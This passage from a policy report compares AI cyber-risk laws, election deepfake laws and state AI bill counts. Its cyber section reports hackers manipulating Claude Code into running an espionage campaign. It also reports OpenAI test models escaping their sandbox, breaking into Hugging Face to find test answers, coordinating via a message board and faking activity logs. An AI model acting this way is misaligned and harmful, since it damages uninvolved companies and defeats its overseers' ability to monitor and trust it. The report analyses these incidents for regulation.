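The legislature may have wanted to separate the new danger of autonomous AI from ordinary crime committed with better tools. But its findings are broader than its definition, because they list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers without any condition about oversight. A developer could follow the definition and leave supervised hacking out of its safety framework. The New York and Illinois acts have the same gap.

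The EU's Code of Practice avoids this gap because its "cyber offence" risk concerns what a model enables, so it covers a person who uses the model as well as one who only starts it. Unintended attacks fit better under the Code's separate loss-of-control risk.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), deals with capability and crime separately. It directs officials to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The model's developer may then give the government early access, but the order expressly rules out a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this approach as treating advanced AI systems as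 potential dual-use tools, which can serve both attackers and defenders.

The same order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to do it. It relies on existing laws against identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. These laws fit attacks in which a person uses AI as a tool or directs it to attack, but not an attack that no human intended.

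China's draft catalogue includes entries on AI tools for writing malicious code and finding software flaws. These entries would apply even if no one used the tools in an attack, but only when the technology left China. A Chinese company could build and sell the same tools at home without breaking this rule. NIST's profile and China's AI Safety Governance Framework define cyber risks but impose no duties.

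### The espionage campaign and the Hugging Face intrusion

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to run much of an espionage campaign with minimal human involvement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had manipulated Claude Code, a version of the model for programming, into automating 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The campaign had about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The attackers breached only a small number of them, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025). This was a directed attack because the hackers set the agent's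 goal.

The intrusion into Hugging Face began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the models to an isolated environment, but they escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours.

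About 1,200 of the agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation and found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But their investigation covered only 18 days, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

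OpenAI found that its own training may have encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools failed, and some received rewards after doing so, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

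### Which laws applied, and was a report due?

| Law or order | Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Enacted but not in force; no sign of damage near the threshold; no report due | In force; damage threshold not met; no report due according to state officials |
| New York and Illinois acts | Not yet signed | Signed but not in force; same damage threshold as California; no report due |
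| EU AI Act and Code | Duties in force, but not yet enforceable; no damage threshold; report possibly due | Same, with a dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not yet issued | Issued; no damage threshold; no reporting duty |
| China's draft export catalogue | Not yet proposed | Not yet proposed |

Even if SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would probably not have had to report the espionage campaign. Three of the act's four kinds of reportable incident require physical injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its developer, and here the hackers deceived the model.

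It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers the campaign, because even with an automation rate of 80 to 90 per cent, a human could exercise meaningful oversight in very little time. An operator who spent five minutes a day choosing targets and approving the next stage could still be in charge of the attack.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits the conduct clause much better, because no human was directing the models when they attacked. Whether the models also evaded their developer's control is more debatable. Fortune (2026) reported that they got out of their test environment, but that OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control its access. The damage in either case was far below $1 billion, and nobody was hurt.

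Only the deception category could therefore have made OpenAI report the intrusion. In a July analysis, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena broke it into three conditions and doubted that the intrusion met them all:

1. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and noted that public reports did not show whether they had hidden their efforts.
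2. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking in a controlled environment, but apparently not an attack on a real company.
3. The deception must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the incident had caused limited financial harm and no injury.

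The findings about faked logs, which came out a month later, make the first condition easier to satisfy. On the second condition, KQED reads the exclusion more broadly and says the law expressly leaves out the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording favours the narrower reading, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI was testing for hacking skill.

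It is uncertain whether the third condition is met. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise its potential for harm to some extent, so hacking skill alone may not be enough. But the logs and the message board are also evidence of how the agents behaved. Hundreds of agents attacked an uninvolved company to finish a task, and some covered their tracks. The same behaviour could be much more dangerous if it affected a hospital or power network.

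On 10 August, before METR and Redwood published their findings, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The 15-day deadline runs from the developer's discovery of a critical safety incident, so a regulator could argue that OpenAI's duty began when it learned of the faked logs. After the hearing, the office maintained that the law should not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

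California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. He could seek a penalty under SB 53 if OpenAI broke its own published framework while running the test, even if no report was due.

California would have learned little from a report anyway, because its form requires only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had received and how long OpenAI took to notice. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, officials would get much the same information sooner.

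The EU's reporting rules fit both events better. A signatory to the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Whether the rules apply to the espionage campaign may depend on which version of Claude the hackers used, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The Act's exemption for research and testing is a serious obstacle to applying them to the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI said the main driver of that attack was a model it used only for internal research.

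OpenAI disclosed its role seven weeks after Executive Order 14409 was issued, when officials still had until 1 August to design the voluntary testing scheme. Even a finished scheme might not have covered the main model, because early access runs for up to 30 days before a developer plans to release a model to other trusted partners, and a developer may never release a research model.

### A power to order shutdowns

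US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to restrict or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Lieu's office presents it as a safeguard against systems that can cause catastrophic harm (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

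The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies only to companies that offer such technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts only revenue from the covered technology, so it would not apply to a bank with $50 billion in revenue and a small AI service.

Under the draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the department could act after any of four events:

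- the system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The damage figure is a tenth of California's, and three of the four events require no damage at all. A company would have 15 days to report one. An emergency order would then work as follows:

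1. The secretary of homeland security consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that one of the four events has occurred.
2. The secretary orders a proportionate response, such as suspending certain accounts, stopping the system from answering or shutting it down.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and activity records, and tells users what to expect as far as practicable. The department checks that it has complied.
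4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

A company that disobeys an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. One with annual AI revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day, so it might pay the fine rather than shut everything down. But the attorney general could also ask a court to make it comply.

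The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion, but the bill might not have allowed an order in that case, because all four events count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The department could argue that the testing ended when the models left their controlled environment, since the bill's definition of red-teaming requires such an environment. OpenAI could reply that the models were still trying to complete its test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

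The bill also leaves unclear whether an attack that people direct an AI to carry out counts as a loss of control. The hackers in the 2025 campaign intended Claude to spy, but Anthropic did not. If neither the developer nor the operator can have intended the goal, the campaign was not a loss of control. If only the developer's intent matters, almost any serious misuse could qualify, and the department would have much more power than the bill's title suggests. Separately, the company would need to be able to suspend accounts that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of lawbreaking, which would help against human hackers.

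A shutdown order would have little effect on copies of a model that people run on their own computers. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that countless open-source models are already available for anyone to download and manipulate. When the department updates the definitions, the bill requires it to consider how companies make weights available, but the bill provides no way to switch off copies already in circulation.

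The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced in July. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu cited further hacks by AI agents and called for Congress to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that by late November Lieu was the new chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted a vote in the session after the election. Congress had still not passed the bill, which would lapse on 3 January 2027.

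### Should rules target capability, use or harm?

Rules based on capability can apply before anyone attacks. OpenAI applied its own rule of this kind to Astra, a model that reached the company's threshold for being able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, Fortune (2026) reported. A law could require such precautions of every developer, including those that would prefer not to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause at certain danger points, KQED reports.

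Defenders need the same skills as attackers. A model that can find an unknown flaw in hospital software can also help the hospital fix it. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to powerful models. A strict limit on capability could leave these organizations with weaker tools than foreign hackers use. Measuring capability also has risks, as OpenAI found when it switched off safeguards to get an accurate result.

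Use-based rules avoid burdening defenders by punishing only people who break into systems. They work against criminal gangs the police can reach, but much less well against a foreign state's hackers, and hardly at all when nobody intended the attack. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have violated American hacking law and led to an indictment or sanctions if a foreign state had carried it out.

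Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law requires reports only after mass casualties or enormous losses, the government will learn little that it would not already know. Such a law does have advantages, since harm is easier to establish than a model's intentions or future abilities, and companies don't have to report every minor security problem. But Arnold and Llerena want reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose failures of safety and security. They also think model theft and loss of control should be reportable even if they do no damage. To limit the work involved, they suggest brief reports for most events and more detail only for serious ones.

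The case for removing the damage threshold from basic incident reports is convincing. A short confidential report takes little effort, and the whole industry learned from the Hugging Face intrusion about how agents behave under pressure to pass a test. Heavy fines and shutdown orders should have a higher threshold, because a mistaken order could interrupt services that hospitals or banks depend on. Representative Ro Khanna would rather regulate the training method behind the incident, through a federal AI safety institute. That could address the cause in OpenAI's case, but it would do nothing about a model that follows a hacker's instructions.

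OpenAI's leaders opposed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, but now want California to strengthen SB 53. Governor Newsom's office says SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. But the act's yearly review covers only the definitions that determine which models and developers it applies to, so legislators would have to amend the definition of a critical safety incident themselves.

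## Synthetic media in elections

California's SB 53 does not cover a fake video of a candidate that causes no injury or property damage, even if it misleads many voters. By June 2026, 31 US states had separate laws on election deepfakes, while only three had passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. South Korea and Brazil ban some election deepfakes. India and the EU rely mainly on labels and on duties for online platforms.

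### The usual elements

Suppose that a week before an election for mayor, someone posts a video in which a candidate admits to taking a bribe. The face and voice are convincing, but AI generated both. Whether the post is unlawful will usually depend on five things:

- Realism: California's AB 2839, a 2024 law, covers sound or pictures that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". A cartoon of the candidate pocketing cash would not count.
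- Subject: most laws protect candidates. Some also cover the voting process, such as a fake election official announcing the wrong polling day.
- Knowledge or intent: the person must usually know that the content is fake, and some laws also require an intent to harm a candidate or influence the vote. A voter who shares the video in good faith is not liable.
- Timing: many laws apply only near an election, typically in the last 60 to 120 days, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.
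- Label: in most states, a clear notice that AI made or altered the content makes it lawful.

Slides from early 2025 in the Alaska Legislature's files add a remedy to this list, the right of the people affected to ask a court to stop the distribution.

These laws mostly cover sound, pictures and video, so they miss deception by text. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A typical deepfake law would not apply to those articles.

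### Prohibition, disclosure and platform duties

A prohibition makes synthetic media unlawful, a disclosure law allows it to circulate with a label, and a platform duty requires websites that carry it to act.

Under Maryland's prohibition, in force since 1 June 2026, labelling the bribe video would not make it lawful. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone knowingly or recklessly created, used or spread a deepfake to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing how people voted. They would also have to show actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The law does not define this harm. In the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), Stefani Langehennig of the University of Denver points out that misleading voters about a candidate is not automatically a violation. The maximum penalty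 is five years in prison and a $5,000 fine.

Louisiana's June 2026 law requires the makers of certain campaign advertisements that falsely depict a candidate to add a clear warning about the use of AI. The bribe video could stay online if it carried the warning, although the candidate could still sue for defamation. Without the warning, a person who damaged the candidate's reputation or deceived voters could face up to two years in prison. The law doesn't cover candidates for federal office, so a fake confession attributed to someone running for Congress needs no warning.

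California's AB 2655, also from 2024, would have required large social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Platforms can stop a video from spreading even when the video's maker is anonymous or abroad. But a duty to remove deepfakes also gives them a reason to delete lawful posts to avoid a dispute.

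### What the count of 31 states includes

The figure of 31 comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers and their staff. According to the Kansas Press Association article, 28 of the states in NCSL's June 2026 report required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even with a label. California and Texas passed the first such laws in 2019, but most states acted in 2024 or later.

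The *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that supports these laws, also leads to a total of 31 states. By 15 June 2026 it listed enacted bills in 33 states, but a court has struck down Hawaii's law, and Massachusetts's expired in February 2025. California counts once, although the *Tracker* lists five enacted bills there, including the two that a federal judge has ruled against.

Other counts differ by a few states. Curi and Deehan (2026) counted 29 states with such laws in August, not including Massachusetts, in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*. The Massachusetts House had passed two replacement bills, but the Senate had not acted on them, so the state had no deepfake law in place for the November midterms.

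Far more bills fail than pass. DU-CAID, a research group at the University of Denver, has tracked roughly 130 bills on AI content in elections. Iowa has eight entries in Public Citizen's table but no law.

Congress has not regulated these advertisements, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* opposes a broad federal law overriding state AI laws because it could remove the state protections without replacing them. For elections, the dispute also has a constitutional side, since the US Constitution gives states the main responsibility for how elections take place, as *AI and Democracy* (Kohler, 2026) notes.

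### Kohls v. Bonta: two California laws, two different grounds

Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody advertisement in 2024 that used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice. On 17 September he sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over AB 2655 and AB 2839. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and X later joined the litigation, *Kohls v. Bonta*, according to the court record in Pollard (2025).

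Judge John Mendez ruled against AB 2655, the platform law, on 5 August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. He did not decide whether the law also violated free speech, according to Particle's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Election Deepfake Ban*. California had agreed in November 2024 not to enforce AB 2655 while the case continued, so no platform had to remove a post under it.

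The judge did reach the constitutional question on AB 2839, which applied to the people who make and spread fakes. He had already blocked most of the law in October 2024. His final reasoning, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), runs as follows:

1. AB 2839 treats speech differently according to its content, its viewpoint and the speaker. A fake that harms a candidate's chances is unlawful, but one that flatters the candidate is not.
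2. The law goes beyond defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. It requires only that harm be "reasonably likely", and anyone who receives the content can sue.
3. It therefore faces strict scrutiny, under which a state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.
4. California has a compelling interest in protecting elections. The court accepted that deepfakes threaten them.
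5. California did not use the least restrictive means. It could have relied on existing law, fact-checking and public education, or limited AB 2839 to false statements about matters such as the time and place of voting.

The act allowed satire with a label, but the judge held this exception unconstitutional because it forced comedians to add words to their work. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and the required text could fill the whole screen in many videos.

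He also found the law too vague. An AI video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others, so its maker could not know in advance whether it was likely to harm the candidate. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody that had started the case.

The final order of 29 August 2025 bars California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, the three content creators who challenged it. The order does not remove the law from the statute book or expressly protect anyone else, although another defendant could cite its reasoning.

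The judgment also creates a problem for the 28 states that require disclosure, because the judge applied strict scrutiny to compulsory labels on political speech. A rule that requires only political committees to label their advertisements is more likely to survive a challenge, since American courts have long accepted rules requiring campaigns to say who paid for an advertisement. California's AB 2355, which the judgment did not cover, is such a rule. It requires the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence".

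### Minnesota's law has survived so far

Minnesota prohibits spreading unauthorised deepfakes of candidates, labelled or not, with intent to injure the candidate or influence an election. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, challenged the law in September 2024. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it while the case continued. She found that Kohls lacked standing, a sufficient legal stake in the dispute, because the law did not apply to his labelled parodies. Franson had waited about 16 months after the law passed to sue, which undermined her claim that she needed urgent protection.

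The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld that decision in February 2026, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026). The court reviewed only whether the judge had acted within her discretion in denying early relief.

X sued separately in 2025. The court paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended but let its Section 230 claim go ahead, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December, Judge Provinzino ruled that X lacked standing for that claim too. The company had not shown that it ever spread deepfakes with the intent the law requires, and it described itself as largely uninvolved in what users post, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

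Minnesota's law remained in force after these rulings, but none of them settled whether it is constitutional. Its intent requirement is narrower than AB 2839's, which makes it easier to defend. But it bans fakes of candidates even when they are labelled, and a court that followed Mendez's reasoning would probably ask why a label was not enough.

### Bans in South Korea and Brazil, labels in India

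South Korea has one of the strictest bans. Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act, in force since January 2024, prohibits making, editing, distributing or showing AI-generated sound, images or video that people would find hard to tell from reality for campaigning in the 90 days before an election. Campaigns may use such material earlier if they label it. Breaking the ban carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. A frontier developer that ignores a safety order under Korea's AI Basic Act faces a fine of at most 30 million won.

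A ban that applies for a fixed period is easy to understand, and election officials do not have to decide whether a fake harms or helps a candidate. But the ban also covers harmless uses. A candidate who used a lifelike AI double to deliver a speech in sign language could break the law in March, even though the same speech could have been legal in January with a label.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court writes campaign rules as well as judging election disputes. Its Resolution 23.732 of February 2024 bans synthetic sound or video that imitates a living, dead or fictional person to help or harm a candidacy, even with permission. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the right to stand or, if already elected, the seat. Other AI-made campaign material needs a label, and platforms can share liability if they do not promptly remove prohibited content.

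For the 2026 elections, the Brazilian court added a ban on publishing new AI-made content that showed a candidate or other public figure, even with a label. The ban ran from 72 hours before voting until 24 hours after it. The court also told AI providers not to let their systems recommend candidates, even if a user asked.

India relies on labels and fast removal. Amendments to its information technology rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require services that generate realistic synthetic media to label it and embed identifying data. Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic and check the answers, much as platforms do under China's labelling rules. They must also remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. These duties apply all year and to every subject. The Election Commission of India issued separate instructions for campaigns in October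 2025, which require a party's label to cover at least 10 per cent of the visible area of an AI-made picture or video.

### Three EU laws and a company accord

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires anyone who uses an AI system to produce a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, except for purely personal use. The companies that supply the tools must mark the output so that software can identify it as artificial. Obvious satire or art needs only a notice that does not spoil the work. These transparency rules began to apply in August 2026 and do not set a special period before elections.

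The Act also lists AI systems intended to influence an election or people's voting behaviour as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight, but only from December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. The listing excludes tools that voters do not encounter directly, such as software for planning a candidate's travel.

Two other laws deal with distribution:

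- The regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires each political advertisement to carry a label identifying it as one and naming its sponsor. It limits the use of personal data to target voters. It does not ban false content, so the bribe video could comply if it had the right labels.
- The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections. It lists the marking of deepfakes as one possible measure. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

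Unlike California's AB 2655, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to manage the overall risk and lets them choose how. A single deepfake left online would not show that a platform had broken the Act.

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to develop detection and provenance tools, look for deceptive content on their services and respond to it appropriately. The accord covered fakes of candidates and election officials as well as false information about how to vote. It did not require companies to remove anything, and it had no penalties.

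Tests by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, suggest that detection tools remain weak. Ahmed reports that in tests between February and August 2026, popular chatbots consistently resisted election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, sound or video, even when they had created the item themselves. Laws that rely on platforms to detect unlabelled fakes will work only if platforms have better tools than these.

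### Satire, consent, labels and chatbots

Four cases show where the definitions differ. The table assumes that each law applies to the election in question.

| Case | California's AB 2839 as enacted | Minnesota | South Korea, last 90 days | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satire with a label | Lawful | Lawful if no reasonable viewer would take it as real | Unlawful if made for campaigning and hard to tell from reality | Unlawful if it imitates a person to help or harm a candidacy |
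| A candidate's fake video of himself or herself | Lawful with a label | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| A labelled attack advertisement with a realistic false confession | Unlawful | Unlawful if meant to injure the candidate or influence the vote | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| A chatbot that persuades voters without any fake | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered by the deepfake ban | Must have a label and may not pose as the candidate |

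Satire is difficult to regulate because the best imitations fool some people. California argued that AB 2839 did not threaten parody, although it had earlier told the court that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real. A test based on a reasonable viewer protects obvious jokes, such as the AI videos from the 2026 campaign that showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, saving the city as Batman (Washington Examiner, *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state*, 2026). The test is harder to apply to a fake fist fight between candidates, shown in one of the Michigan advertisements described in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026).

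Requiring consent protects the person shown in an AI video, but the video can still mislead voters. For example, a seriously ill candidate could publish an AI video of themselves giving a vigorous speech that never took place. Minnesota's law would allow this because the candidate had agreed to it. Brazil's would forbid it, but would also forbid a realistic AI version of the candidate's voice reading a true statement.

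A disclosure law permits labelled attack advertisements that a prohibition could ban. It would allow the Republican National Committee's 2023 advertisement about an imagined second Biden term, which carried the words "Built entirely with AI imagery". It would also allow a labelled false confession, even if viewers missed the label or saw a copy without it. Candidates have begun to use other legal routes. Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, received a cease-and-desist demand, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026).

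Chatbots fall outside nearly all of these laws because they do not imitate anyone. Campaigns already use them to talk with voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that they can give false information or make promises that the campaign does not endorse. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that, before the 2024 American election, a conversation with a chatbot that favoured Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. Participants in an experiment may listen longer than ordinary voters would, but few studies have found effects this large from campaign advertisements.

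EU law covers such a chatbot most broadly. The provider must ensure that people know they are talking to AI, and if the system's purpose is to influence votes, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027. If the chatbot runs on one of the most capable models, the model's developer may also have to assess the risk of harmful manipulation under the Code of Practice.

### How much have deepfakes affected elections?

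The best-known American case is a January 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden won. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the call, $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025. Regulators could therefore punish the call under existing law, but only after the vote.

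Studies of the 2024 elections found fewer deceptive deepfakes than many people had feared:

- Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no deceptive intent in half of the cases they examined. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.
- Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year.
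- The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election. It cautioned that researchers lacked good data on voters' behaviour.

The R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) reports that legislators in 25 states still considered new proposals the following year.

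The use of synthetic media in elections had grown by 2026. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 American political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, backed by nearly $80 million in spending. About seven in ten had no AI disclosure. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute many of the missing disclosures to the patchwork of state laws. But the count includes harmless uses, such as an AI-generated background, and does not measure how many advertisements broke the law or how many voters were misled.

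Evidence on labels is also mixed. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, labels on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the claims. Labels that only identified the content as AI-generated did little to change whether people said they would share it. In another study, people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, so labels can also cast doubt on accurate information. In a presentation to Vermont legislators for the NCSL, Kuckuk (2025) called the effects of disclosure small and noted that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. That gives campaigns a reason to avoid AI or omit the label.

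These findings weaken the argument that deepfakes are already deciding national elections, but they do not show that the laws are unnecessary. National studies could easily miss a fake that moved 200 votes in a town election, and a convincing recording released the night before a vote leaves little time for a correction. Mendez accepted California's interest as compelling based on expert evidence and examples such as the New Hampshire call, without requiring proof that a deepfake had changed a result.

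*Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) argues that laws should punish specific forms of election deception, whatever tool is used. A definition limited to AI lets a liar switch to ordinary editing software, while a broad definition may cover routine photo editing. The paper also reports that election officials now worry less about fake candidate advertisements than about fake evidence of fraud. During California's June 2026 primary, people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting in Los Angeles County.

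A law against knowingly faking voting instructions or ballot-counting footage would address that danger and leave most satire alone. The rule on voting instructions is the safer part, because officials can quickly prove that a polling date is false and Mendez named such a rule as a narrower alternative. Fake footage of a count often appears after the polls close, so the law would need to stay in force until officials certify the result. South Korea's 90-day ban, which ends on election day, would not cover it.

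## How much AI legislation there is, and which risks it covers

American AI legislation covers many subjects, including election deepfakes. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, on matters including housing, schools, energy and the courts, and about one in eight became law. Researchers have used a language model to sort AI laws and policies by the risks they address. The results are a good guide to how often American federal documents address the security of AI systems, but not to how often they address the theft of model weights.

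### State bills and state laws

NCSL, which counted 31 states with election deepfake laws, also tracks AI bills in general. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) gives NCSL's 2025 total as 1,033 bills. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers in 44 states and Washington, D.C. had introduced over 800 in the new session by 20 March 2026.

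Other totals are higher. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts the number of AI bills in 2025 at over 1,200, nearly double the 2024 total. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) gives more than 1,500 for the 2026 session. These trackers probably define an AI bill differently, so the rise from 1,033 to 1,500 is a poor measure of growth.

Most state AI bills fail; the policy tracker MultiState found that states enacted 136 of 1,136 in 2025, or 12 per cent. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) used these figures to reply to David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who had cited 1,200 state bills as evidence that the states were all going in different directions.

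Counts of enacted laws differ too. In *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) report roughly 100 new laws in 38 states for 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives 150, up from fewer than 10 in 2020. The Stanford researchers searched the websites of all 50 state legislatures and counted only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". That rule would exclude a deepfake law that used only the term "synthetic media" but include a long education act that mentioned artificial intelligence once.

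A few states pass many of these laws. California enacted 20 in 2025, Texas 12 and New York 10. From 2016 to 2025, California enacted 62, followed by Maryland with 28, Virginia with 25 and Utah with 24. New York enacted 18 and Illinois 15, while Missouri and Rhode Island enacted none.

By 1 July 2026, states had enacted another 109 AI laws and 28 laws on data centres, slightly behind the pace of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The figures come from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. Counting the data-centre laws as AI laws would raise the total from 109 to 137.

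Many of the bills place no duty on any AI company. The Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, found that about 30 per cent of NCSL's 2025 bills set obligations for industry. (The bills it sorted total 980, not 1,033.) The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* grouped state bills by theme and found that the most common was governance of the public sector, with 223 bills.

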